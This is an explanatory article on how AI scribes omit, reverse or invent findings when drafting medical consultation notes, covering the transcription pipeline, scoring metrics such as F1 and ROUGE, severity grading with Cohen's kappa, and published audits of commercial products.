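# Omission and negation errors in AI-generated summaries of medical consultations

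## How a consultation becomes a written note

An AI scribe is software that records or transcribes a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. The note, which the clinician files after seeing the patient, covers what the patient reported, what the examination showed, how the clinician interpreted this and what happens next. Colleagues who have never met the patient will rely on it. Older dictation software typed up what a doctor chose to say into a microphone, whereas an AI scribe works from the conversation itself, in which much of the meaning depends on one-word answers to questions.

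Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*. Clinicians confirm consent, press a record button in a mobile app and talk to the patient as usual. After they stop the recording, a draft is usually ready to review in under a minute.

The transcript is the written record of what people said during the consultation. The draft note is the AI scribe's output before a clinician corrects or signs it. Scoring a draft requires something to compare it with, usually a reference note written by a clinician.

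### An invented consultation

The following consultation and its two notes are invented. A 54-year-old patient tells a doctor about breathlessness and three days of chest tightness when climbing stairs. The doctor asks, "Any pain down your arm?" The patient answers, "No." The patient also denies having a cough, may have had a fever on Sunday, is allergic to penicillin, and stopped taking ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, two weeks ago. The patient's father had a heart attack at 50.

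The reference note reads:

> 54-year-old with three days of chest tightness on climbing stairs. Breathless. No arm pain. No cough. Possible fever on Sunday. Allergic to penicillin. Stopped ramipril two weeks ago. Father had a heart attack at 50.

The draft note reads:

> 54-year-old with three days of chest tightness on exertion. Reports breathlessness and arm pain. No cough. Takes ramipril. Father had a heart attack at 50.

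| Established in the consultation | In the draft note |
|---|---|
| Chest tightness for three days, on climbing stairs | Recorded |
| Breathlessness | Recorded |
| No arm pain | Reversed: "arm pain" |
| No cough | Recorded |
| Possible fever on Sunday | Missing |
| Penicillin allergy | Missing |
| Ramipril stopped two weeks ago | Altered: "Takes ramipril" |
| Father's heart attack at 50 | Recorded |

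The draft has four faults. The penicillin allergy and the possible fever are omissions, meaning clinically relevant information that was established in the consultation but is missing from the note. The arm pain and the ramipril are commission errors, meaning content that is invented or altered.

A negated finding is a symptom, sign or disease that a note states to be absent, such as "no cough". Some negated findings are included for completeness. Others are pertinent negatives, whose absence helps to rule a diagnosis in or out, such as "no arm pain" in a patient with a tight chest. A negation error records a finding as present when the patient denied it, or as absent when the patient affirmed it, so the draft loses a true statement and gains a false one. The ramipril fault looks similar but concerns timing, since the patient did take the drug until two weeks ago.

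### From sound to signature

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes the technology as a chain in which each stage works only from the previous stage's output. The chain starts with a microphone, which records only sound. If a patient shakes their head in answer to a question about their arm, the recording contains the question followed by silence. Kuhn's examples of information lost this way include gestures, side remarks, and findings and reasoning that the doctor doesn't say aloud.

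Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text by picking a probable sequence of words. More than one sequence may fit the audio when people mumble or talk over each other, and a small error can reverse a finding. In an example from *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a patient with red, tender skin says they "don't see that larger circular rash". When there is background noise, the transcript omits "don't", and the note records a rash that the patient denied.

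Jiang and colleagues ran 272 simulated consultations through the same speech recogniser and language model, first clean and then with noise added. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, so a missing "don't" counts the same as a missing "um". With the mildest steady background noise, this rate rose by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of outputs rated unsafe roughly doubled from 13.6%. A language model rated the outputs against facts that physicians had checked, so its mistakes affect that figure. Negation mismatches also increased. Under the loudest steady noise, the word error rate was still only 20.6%, but the share of consultations with at least one finding flipped in the transcript had risen from 19% to 40%.

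The software also has to work out who was speaking. Singapore General Hospital's in-house scribe identifies speakers word by word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrites the transcript as a note. If the speaker labels are wrong, the meaning can change even when every word is kept. Kuhn warns that a clinician's question can become something the patient reported, or a relative's illness can become the patient's own. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which the software attributes a patient's symptom to the clinician and so turns a complaint into a clinical finding. In the invented consultation, attributing "pain down your arm" to the patient would be enough to produce the draft's false report of arm pain.

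Next, a language model selects what to include and rewords it. A summariser can copy whole sentences (extractive summarisation) or write new ones (abstractive summarisation). Copying is more faithful, as Feng, Feng and Qin (2021) point out in *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization*, but it works badly on conversation. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, attribute this to speakers talking in fragments, scattering one piece of information over several turns, and correcting what they said earlier. For example, a patient's "No" is meaningless to a later reader without the question, so the model has to combine the question and answer in a new sentence.

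A model can combine a doctor's question and the patient's answer incorrectly even when the transcript is accurate. *Dr. Summarize* (Joshi, Katariya and colleagues, 2020) used typed conversations from a telemedicine service, so speech recognition played no part. One doctor asked whether the patient had taken any medication for the problem, the patient typed "no", and the baseline model wrote "took medication for it." Another patient said yes to chest pain while coughing, and the same model wrote "no chest pain while coughing". The model was a small network trained on 1,365 short exchanges and far weaker than those in current scribes, so its failure rate is only of historical interest. But Kuhn's 2026 review still lists the reversal of denied symptoms among the faults of the note-writing stage.

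Selection is also an obvious source of omissions, since the model has to leave things out to condense the consultation. It can also keep the wrong version of a fact. Kuhn notes that a draft may preserve a statement that the speaker later corrected. This could produce "Takes ramipril" if a patient lists the drug first and later mentions stopping it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes in *One note in three* and found a treatment recorded as delivered even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

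The later stages remove most transcription errors. Kuhn cites a test of five products on 14 simulated consultations in which 19.5% of the transcript errors reached the notes. But an accurate transcript does not guarantee an accurate note, because rewording also introduces errors.

The model also has to put each statement under a heading. The most familiar scheme is SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan, and StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, calls it widely used. Sindhu (2020), in *What are SOAP notes?*, sorts the contents as follows:

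- **Subjective:** the main complaint and its history, past illnesses, and current medicines.
- **Objective:** vital signs, examination and test results.
- **Assessment:** the clinician's synthesis, including the diagnoses still in play.
- **Plan:** further tests, treatment and follow-up.

Everything in the invented consultation belongs under the subjective heading, because it is all the patient's own account. Moving a statement to another section changes who vouches for it. If "No leg swelling" is moved from subjective to objective, it means that somebody looked at the legs, not just that the patient has noticed no swelling. Fox and colleagues found history written up as physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, where no physical examination was possible. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) reviewed a year of feedback on one company's scribe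 and found that content in the wrong section made up 10% of the complaints, weighted by user.

Finally, the clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and is then responsible for its content even if software wrote it. This is the last chance to catch a lost or reversed fact. A doctor who remembers the patient's answer may notice the false arm pain, because it is on the page. The draft contains no sign of the missing allergy, and Kuhn notes that omissions in general may be harder to detect than plainly wrong insertions. Fox and colleagues remark that the clinician's signature is the standard reassurance about these products, then report a verified failure in 31.3% of the notes they audited.

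### Precision, recall and F1

Most ways of scoring a note rely on counting matches, and the same three quantities recur. The table contains eight facts besides the patient's age. The draft makes six statements about them, and four are correct.

Precision is the share of reported items that are right, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. Recall is the share of items that belong in the note that the draft gets right, here 4 out of 8, or 50%. An omission lowers recall but not precision. The reversed statement about arm pain lowers both because it replaces a true statement with a false one.

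F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the draft, this gives an F1 of 57%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a cautious draft that includes almost nothing can't score well. A note containing only "No cough" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 12.5%. The ordinary average of the two is 56%, but F1 is 22%.

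These figures depend on prior choices. Splitting "three days" and "on climbing stairs" into separate facts would change all of them. Pooling would also change them. Joshi and colleagues add up the counts over all their summaries before dividing, so a long summary weighs more than a short one. The calculation also gives the penicillin allergy the same weight as a possible fever on Sunday.

### Fluent text and word overlap

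The draft note reads as well as an accurate one would. A language model builds text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, and "breathlessness and arm pain" is a very likely phrase in a note about a tight chest. Kuhn writes that "fluency is not evidence of fidelity". Readers may check a note less carefully than they should when it sounds like a clinician wrote it.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had several models write reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. The two whose reports scored best on text similarity, ChatGPT-5.0 and MedGemma-27B, located disease at the right disc with a balanced accuracy of 50 to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Reading a scan is a different job from summarising a conversation, so the accuracy figure does not carry over to AI scribes. But the result is a reason to be cautious about them, because it shows that a report can score well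 on wording and still get the findings wrong.

Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a set of measures based on the words a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Each is normally reported as an F1 score.

The invented reference note has 35 words, counting "54-year-old" as one. If a summary copies the note but omits the "No" before "arm pain", it reports a false symptom. All 34 of its words still match, so precision is 100%, recall is 34 out of 35, and ROUGE-1 is 98.6%. If the summary instead keeps the "No" and changes only "Breathless" to "Short of breath", the clinical meaning stays the same, but ROUGE-1 falls to 94.4%, a drop about four times as large as the one caused by the false symptom.

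Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real test material. They planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in up to 40 reference notes from a public collection and measured the drop in ROUGE-1 (scored from 0 to 1). Inventing a normal examination finding lowered the score by 0.016, and swapping the patient's sex lowered it by 0.004. Moving a sentence from the plan into the history did not change the score, because all the words were still there. The largest drop among the eleven, 0.030, came from a stylistic fault, rewriting the chief complaint as a narrative. For comparison, deleting 15% of the words at random lowered the score by 0.081. None of the eleven defects simply reversed a negation, but swapping the patient's sex is an edit of about the same size.

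Newer scores use a language model to compare meanings instead of counting identical words, but the standard versions are poor at detecting negation. When Palau and colleagues reversed negations in spine reports, BERTScore, a common score of this kind, fell by 6.6%, exactly as much as it fell for a harmless paraphrase. Surface changes such as added boilerplate lowered it by 11.5%. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) had already shown this weakness in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, where a similar score, BLEURT, gave 0.67 on a scale of 0 to 1 to a sentence that contradicts its reference. After they retrained a small version of BLEURT on negated and paraphrased sentence pairs, it separated the two far better.

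Joshi and colleagues added a component to one of their summarisers to make it attend to negation words. Its F1 for marking findings as absent rose from 76.9 to 81.5, although the results varied enough that the gain is uncertain. Its ROUGE-L score fell from 56.4 to 54.5, so developers using ROUGE-L to choose between the two models would have kept the one without the component.

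## Which missing or reversed findings can harm a patient

A good note leaves out most of what people say in a consultation, including small talk, reassurance and repetition. The invented draft also changes "on climbing stairs" to "on exertion", and few colleagues would object. Missing information should therefore count as an omission only if a later reader could make a worse decision without it.

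In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the facts that a complete note must contain. Its lists averaged 42.4 facts per consultation, compared with 24.1 for lists written by human authors. A second pass kept only facts without which "a competent clinician would consider the note deficient", which cut the averages to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the source of the consultations.

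Clinicians and models can disagree about what a note needs. In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues used a panel of language models to try to refute every suspected error, then had a model review 40 of the suspected omissions that the panel had rejected. The model classified 17 as immaterial, 9 as facts not required in that kind of note, 10 as facts that appeared elsewhere in the note, and one as spurious. It classified the other three as wrongly rejected: an instruction to see the GP within a few days, a dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the description of a planned operation with the reason for its urgency. A physician on the research team considered all three acceptable to leave out, though other doctors might well want the GP appointment in the note.

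Importance also depends on the patient. One scribe in the audit left out advice to stay off work, which might matter little for many patients but mattered more for this one, who was a nurse. "No arm pain" matters in the invented consultation but would be unnecessary in a note about an ingrown toenail.

### Five kinds of error

The invented draft shows only some of the ways a note can go wrong. The table gives a working list, with an example of each from the audit by Fox and colleagues.

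| Error type | In the consultation | In the scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The clinician asked about allergies, the patient answered, and the clinician prescribed a drug | No allergy status |
| Negation error | The patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness | Patient denies swelling and redness |
| Uncertainty turned into fact | The patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7% | A definite 7.0% |
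| Wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had breast cancer |
| Retracted plan recorded as done | The clinician proposed a thumb splint, took it back in the next breath and chose a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |

Apart from the omission, these are all commission errors, and most are hard to spot because they stay close to something that somebody really said. A reader who half remembers a conversation about breast cancer in the family won't notice that the summary says "mother" instead of "grandmother". But a mother is a closer relative, so the change could make the patient's own risk look higher.

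In the blood sugar case, the scribe dropped the "about" and also changed the number. Many people with diabetes aim for an HbA1c of around 7%, so a patient who was probably above target now looks on target. In the invented consultation, writing "fever on Sunday" would be a single error, stating as fact something the patient was unsure about.

The breast cancer and splint errors each came from a single consultation. They show that scribes can make these mistakes, but not how often.

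### How an error reaches the patient

Clinicians made similar mistakes long before AI scribes existed. In 2017, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their visit notes online (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, 2020). Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note, 21.1% believed they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those called it serious. In a smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information to Identify Potential Errors*, 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) found errors.

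The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes. Among people who had read one note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Only 21.7% of the invited patients replied, and nobody checked their reports against the records or their later outcomes. Some of the "mistakes" may be disagreements with the doctor. Still, the patients' descriptions help show how a faulty note can affect care.

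An allergy missing from the summary can harm the patient when a doctor later prescribes a drug. Suppose the invented patient develops a chest infection next month and sees a different doctor, who checks the last note, finds no allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The doctor may still ask about allergies, the patient may mention the allergy, or a pharmacist may have an older record, so the omission leads to harm only if these other safeguards also fail.

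NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, cites 18,079 drug allergy incidents reported between 2005 and 2013, including 6 deaths and 19 severe harms. About 13,000 were near misses. In most of the incidents, staff prescribed, dispensed or gave a drug to a patient already known to be allergic to it or its class. Staff can also overlook a correctly recorded allergy, so not all of these incidents can be blamed on faulty notes. But one patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues reported that, before an operation, their record omitted an allergy that had previously caused anaphylaxis, a life-threatening reaction.

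An invented allergy can also be dangerous. In one chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues used to test the scribes, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one product recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted that note might withhold it.

A reversed pertinent negative changes which diagnosis looks likely. In the invented draft, the false "arm pain" makes a heart problem look more probable than the patient's answers did, which could lead to an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. The opposite mistake would usually be worse. If the patient had reported arm pain and the note said "no arm pain", the next doctor would have one less reason to suspect a heart problem. One patient surveyed by Bell and colleagues had reported chest pain, tightness and palpitations, but found the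 whole symptom checklist marked negative. Another, a pianist who had come because of hand pain, found that the note recorded none.

Omitting a pertinent negative can also cause problems. A doctor may decide that a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle partly because the patient denied arm pain, sweating and breathlessness. If the note leaves out those denials, a colleague can't see that reasoning and may repeat the assessment or distrust the conclusion.

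The ramipril fault could mislead whoever next measures the patient's blood pressure. If the reading is high and the note says "Takes ramipril", the doctor will probably conclude that ramipril isn't enough and raise the dose or add a second drug, although the patient is taking nothing. The doctor also has no prompt to ask why the patient stopped, and the reason might be a side effect that rules the drug out. Bell and colleagues heard from patients whose notes still showed drugs they no longer took as active. AI scribes can also list a drug that nobody mentioned. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug.

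Finally, an error in the plan can mean that a patient misses a test or doesn't seek urgent help. One scribe recorded an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, as performed when reception still had to find a slot for it. Anyone who relies on that note has no reason to book the test. In another consultation, the clinician described sudden weight gain as a warning sign that called for urgent contact, but in the note this became advice to book a routine appointment. A third note included the advice for gastroenteritis but omitted the diagnosis.

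Some patients in the 2017 survey said that errors like these had caused them problems. One was referred for physical therapy on the wrong body part, which led to two more visits and what the patient called a significant delay in treatment. Others mentioned distress, late diagnoses and lost days at work.

### Why silence about a symptom is ambiguous

If the invented draft had left out arm pain instead of reversing it, a colleague reading the note a week later couldn't tell whether the patient had denied it or the doctor had never asked. A denial would be some evidence against a heart problem, but if the doctor never asked, there is no such evidence and somebody should ask now. It is also possible that the patient said yes and the scribe left out the answer. The colleague would need the transcript to find out which of these happened.

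When a summary doesn't mention a symptom, readers have to guess why, and they may guess differently. One doctor may assume that a colleague would have written down anything important, and conclude that the patient doesn't have the symptom. Another may treat anything unrecorded as unknown and ask the patient again. Asking again is safer but takes longer, and the patient may answer less carefully the second time.

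The ambiguity is most dangerous with allergies, because readers can easily take a blank to mean "none". The omission in the table therefore matters even if the patient reported no allergies, since recording that answer shows the next prescriber that somebody checked.

Recording a denial wherever a finding is missing would make things worse. A patient told Bell and colleagues that a cardiologist kept writing that the patient "denied" symptoms "that he never asked me about and that I never denied having". Templates that enter a full set of negative answers by default can cause this error. AI scribes can make a similar one. Fox and colleagues found that some notes included negative history that nobody had asked about. In one case, the clinician asked only whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the scribe recorded that the patient had received this advice in the current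 consultation.

A useful note keeps the pertinent negatives, meaning the denials that affected the decision, and adds none that the patient didn't give. A reader who knows that a note may contain invented denials can't rely on the real ones either. Recording every "no" the patient said doesn't help much, because the two or three that affected the decision are hard to find in a long list.

### Grading how much an error matters

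Researchers usually need a written scale to separate serious errors from trivial ones. The companion paper by Fox and colleagues includes one with three grades. A critical error would plausibly change what clinicians do, delay or misdirect care, or create a safety risk. A supporting error makes the note less complete, clear or defensible, but probably doesn't change what happens next. A peripheral error has no plausible clinical consequence.

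Graders apply the scale, or rubric, in a fixed order:

1. Would a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. If not, does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, as a missing allergy does? If so, it is also critical.
3. If not, does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
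4. Anything else is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one. The instructions also require graders to ignore how dramatic the topic sounds. A dull line in the drug list can be critical, and a vividly described symptom can be peripheral if it has gone away and doesn't affect the plan.

Without such a scale, even similar models disagree about which details matter. Fox and colleagues had two successive generations of one model family grade the same 171 details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement. Two graders who each labelled 70% of items critical and 30% supporting at random would agree on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

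Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models' kappa was only 0.177. They agreed on 66% of grades, and this kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 58.7%. Their agreement was therefore 7.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 41.3. The disagreement was also lopsided. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

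Two graders reached a kappa of 0.662 with the written rubric. The paper acknowledges that this can't be cleanly compared with the earlier result, because the second pair of models came from different families and graded a different set of 683 details. When the rubric was used with the original, harder design, in which the graders work from separately written lists of details, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement. It also made the models more severe. One graded 64% of a set of 472 details as critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it.

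Doctors also checked the grades, because models can agree with each other and still be wrong. A physician on the research team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades and matched 14 of them. The physician agreed with the models on only three of the seven facts they had graded critical. In the audit, the same physician and an independent clinician graded 32 verified errors between them without seeing the rubric's grades. They matched 25 and were never more than one grade away. Where they differed, the physician always graded higher and the independent clinician always graded lower. The line between critical and supporting therefore depends partly on the grader, and a count of "critical" errors could change noticeably with a different one.

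The four faults in the invented draft could be graded like this:

| Fault in the draft | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy missing | Critical | A later prescriber may give penicillin |
| "Arm pain" when the patient denied it | Critical | It could turn a clinic referral into an emergency admission |
| "Takes ramipril" when the patient had stopped | Critical | A doctor may add to a treatment that the patient isn't taking |
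| Possible fever missing | Supporting | It adds to the picture but probably doesn't change the next step |

The allergy is the easiest to grade, because the rubric lists a missing drug allergy as an example of a critical error. The arm pain is more debatable. The patient is breathless, has a tight chest when climbing stairs, and has a family history of heart disease (a father who had a heart attack at 50), so a cautious doctor might send the patient to hospital with or without arm pain, which would make the error only supporting. The fever could deserve a higher grade, because fever with chest symptoms can point to an infection or inflammation around the heart. But it was only a possible fever, and the rule for doubtful cases favours the lower grade.

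### How much of the harm is observed

All these grades are predictions. A reviewer who calls an error in an AI draft critical means that it would plausibly affect care if it stayed in the record and somebody relied on it, not that anyone was hurt. Fox and colleagues used simulated and scripted consultations with no real patients, and they did not measure which errors a clinician would have caught before signing. Their case for harm from AI drafts is therefore an inference from reviewers' ratings and what is known about errors in medical records generally.

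That inference is strongest for allergies, because reports describe deaths and severe harm after patients received drugs they were known to be allergic to. It is weaker for reversed symptoms and lost follow-up, where the evidence here is patients' own accounts and clinical reasoning about what a misled doctor would do.

Errors from AI scribes have reached patients' records. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, has found scribes making these errors. Both reports show that mistakes can get past the clinician's review, but a wrong entry does not by itself mean that a patient was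 harmed.

It is also unclear whether AI drafts are more dangerous than the notes they replace. The patients surveyed in 2017 were complaining about notes that predate the current generation of scribes, and Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes of the same consultations for comparison. An AI scribe could introduce new errors and still make patients safer overall if tired doctors typing from memory leave out even more.

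## How often AI scribes make these errors

Published error rates for AI scribes include 1.47% and 96.5%. The first is the share of sentences in a set of notes that contained invented content, and the second is the share of notes in which a lenient reviewer found at least one thing to correct. Both could be true of the same notes, so readers can't interpret a rate without knowing what the researchers counted and how strict they were.

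### How an audit is built

An audit can use real or simulated consultations. Real visits produce the most realistic notes, but reviewers may have only the doctor's memory to check them against. With actors or a script, researchers can run the same conversation through several products and keep an exact record of it, but simulated consultations tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones.

Some simulations resemble real consultations more closely than others. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 16 specialists at a simulation centre of the US Veterans Health Administration talked to actors while two products recorded the same conversations. Some scenarios included a translator, a family member or a noisy interruption. Other researchers play a recording to the product or give it a typed transcript, which removes any chance that the software mishears.

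The doctor who saw the patient, another clinician with the transcript, or a language model then has to find the errors. Reviewers who start from a list of facts that the note should contain will find omissions fairly easily, while those who start from the note itself are more likely to find statements that look wrong.

Researchers also have to choose what to count. The invented draft has five sentences and four faults, and its result depends on the measure:

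| Measure | Count in the invented draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one error | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Errors that are omissions | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Note sentences with invented or altered content | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Established facts missing from the note | 2 of 8 | 25% |

The share of errors that are omissions is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many errors there are. If a developer fixed the errors about arm pain and ramipril but not the missing allergy and fever, the note would be safer, but the share would rise from 50% to 100%.

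### What doctors found when they checked the notes

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial products with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's. Two residents read each script for each product, which gave 44 drafts that the residents then checked for errors.

Of the 44 drafts, 31 (70%) contained errors, 127 in total. The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% and 25%. The residents had just read the conversation aloud, so they may have noticed more gaps than a doctor would at the end of a busy clinic.

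In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) instead graded notes against a checklist of each case's key elements. They produced the notes by running recordings of 14 simulated visits through five products. Omissions were again the most common error, at 76.3% of all errors. Fox and colleagues, who cite these results, give the overall error rate as 26.3% of note elements.

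AI-generated notes can be rated well overall and still contain errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products on recordings of four primary care visits and rated all six good to excellent on a three-point scale. None of the products was consistently free of errors, and common errors included omissions. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that AI drafts were fluent and clear but weaker on factual accuracy and on capturing new medications.

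Most of these results come from simulated visits. The most useful figures from real visits are in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), which describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a short survey about 356 of them. To measure omissions, the survey asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone.

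| Concern | Drafts affected | Drafts where the physician saw a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 (2%) |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real content wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

"Serious risk" here means a rating of 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, assuming nobody corrects the error. Omissions were more common than inventions, but 11% of them posed a serious risk, compared with 22% of inventions.

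In the pilot, physicians found no significant error, meaning none that they rated 4 or 5, in 94.7% of the drafts (337 of 356). Only 68% (242) raised no concerns at all. Both figures are accurate, but a hospital that quoted only the first would give a much better impression of the product than one that quoted only the second.

Both figures probably make the drafts look better than they were. The physicians were volunteers judging their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and they had to rely on memory to spot omissions. Most also reviewed fewer than the 20 notes requested, and the notes they chose may not be typical.

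In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) generated 450 notes with GPT-4, mostly from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to review them. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

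Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained invented content. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the note. The omission percentage is low partly because the transcripts include every greeting and "okay". On average, each note had 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, so omissions made up 90% of the errors.

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They rated 44% of the inventions as major, but only 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions were so much more common, though, that major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84.

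The totals also mix good and bad ways of using the model, because the researchers were experimenting with its instructions. The doctors found 47 major omissions in one set of 25 notes, for which GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing, and none in the best set. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software, and they tested only an early version of GPT-4. Their figures are therefore better evidence of which errors are common than of how many errors a current scribe makes.

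### A census of three commercial scribes

The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues is the most detailed count of errors in current products. They used 142 consultations: 57 recorded in the UK with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated US visits, and 40 that they wrote themselves. The three products generated 565 notes, as one product wrote two versions of each note. None of the products had access to a patient record.

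Language models did most of the checking, in three steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for a specific kind of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the twelfth. This produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model's importance ratings cut the list to 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining suspicion, and a third model decided when they disagreed. They upheld 618.

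At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some of the 618 findings are the same error caught in several passes, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medication lists.

Some of the errors might not occur in a hospital that connects its scribe to the patient's record. When a recording didn't reveal a patient's name or sex, the products often made one up, and they turned phrases such as "yesterday" into specific dates. Without these errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. That is only a rough estimate for a connected scribe, because the record might not prevent all of them and could introduce others.

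The overall rate also depends on the mixture of consultations, and the ones the researchers wrote themselves lowered it. The rate was 43.4% for the recorded UK consultations, 18.3% for 30 that the researchers deliberately filled with details scribes tend to get wrong, and 13.5% for the other ten they wrote.

The three products had errors in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. The product with the lowest rate received typed transcripts while the other two worked from audio, so these rates don't rank the products fairly. The note's format also matters. One product accounted for all 53 findings in which the note left out a likely diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient.

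Doctors checked a small sample of the results. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but then rejected, and the doctors judged all 13 genuine. The models may have rejected many real errors, or doctors may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake, but the sample can't show which explanation is right.

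The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, so they benefit commercially if buyers conclude that scribes need more evaluation. They didn't test any product of their own, and they published their instructions to the models and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings. Outsiders can repeat the method but can't recheck the original notes, because the researchers didn't release them or name the scribes.

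### How the standard of review changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewer's instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 suspected errors. The original instruction was to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. The new instruction was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

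| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that were upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The headline rate of 31.3% would probably have been much higher if the researchers had used only GPT-5.5.

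None of these figures is the true error rate, because a strict reviewer leaves out some real mistakes and a lenient one includes matters of taste. The difference is clearest for complaints about text under the wrong heading, of which the strict panel upheld 4.3% in the sample and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Whether such text counts as an error depends on whether the review is meant to find dangerous notes or untidy ones.

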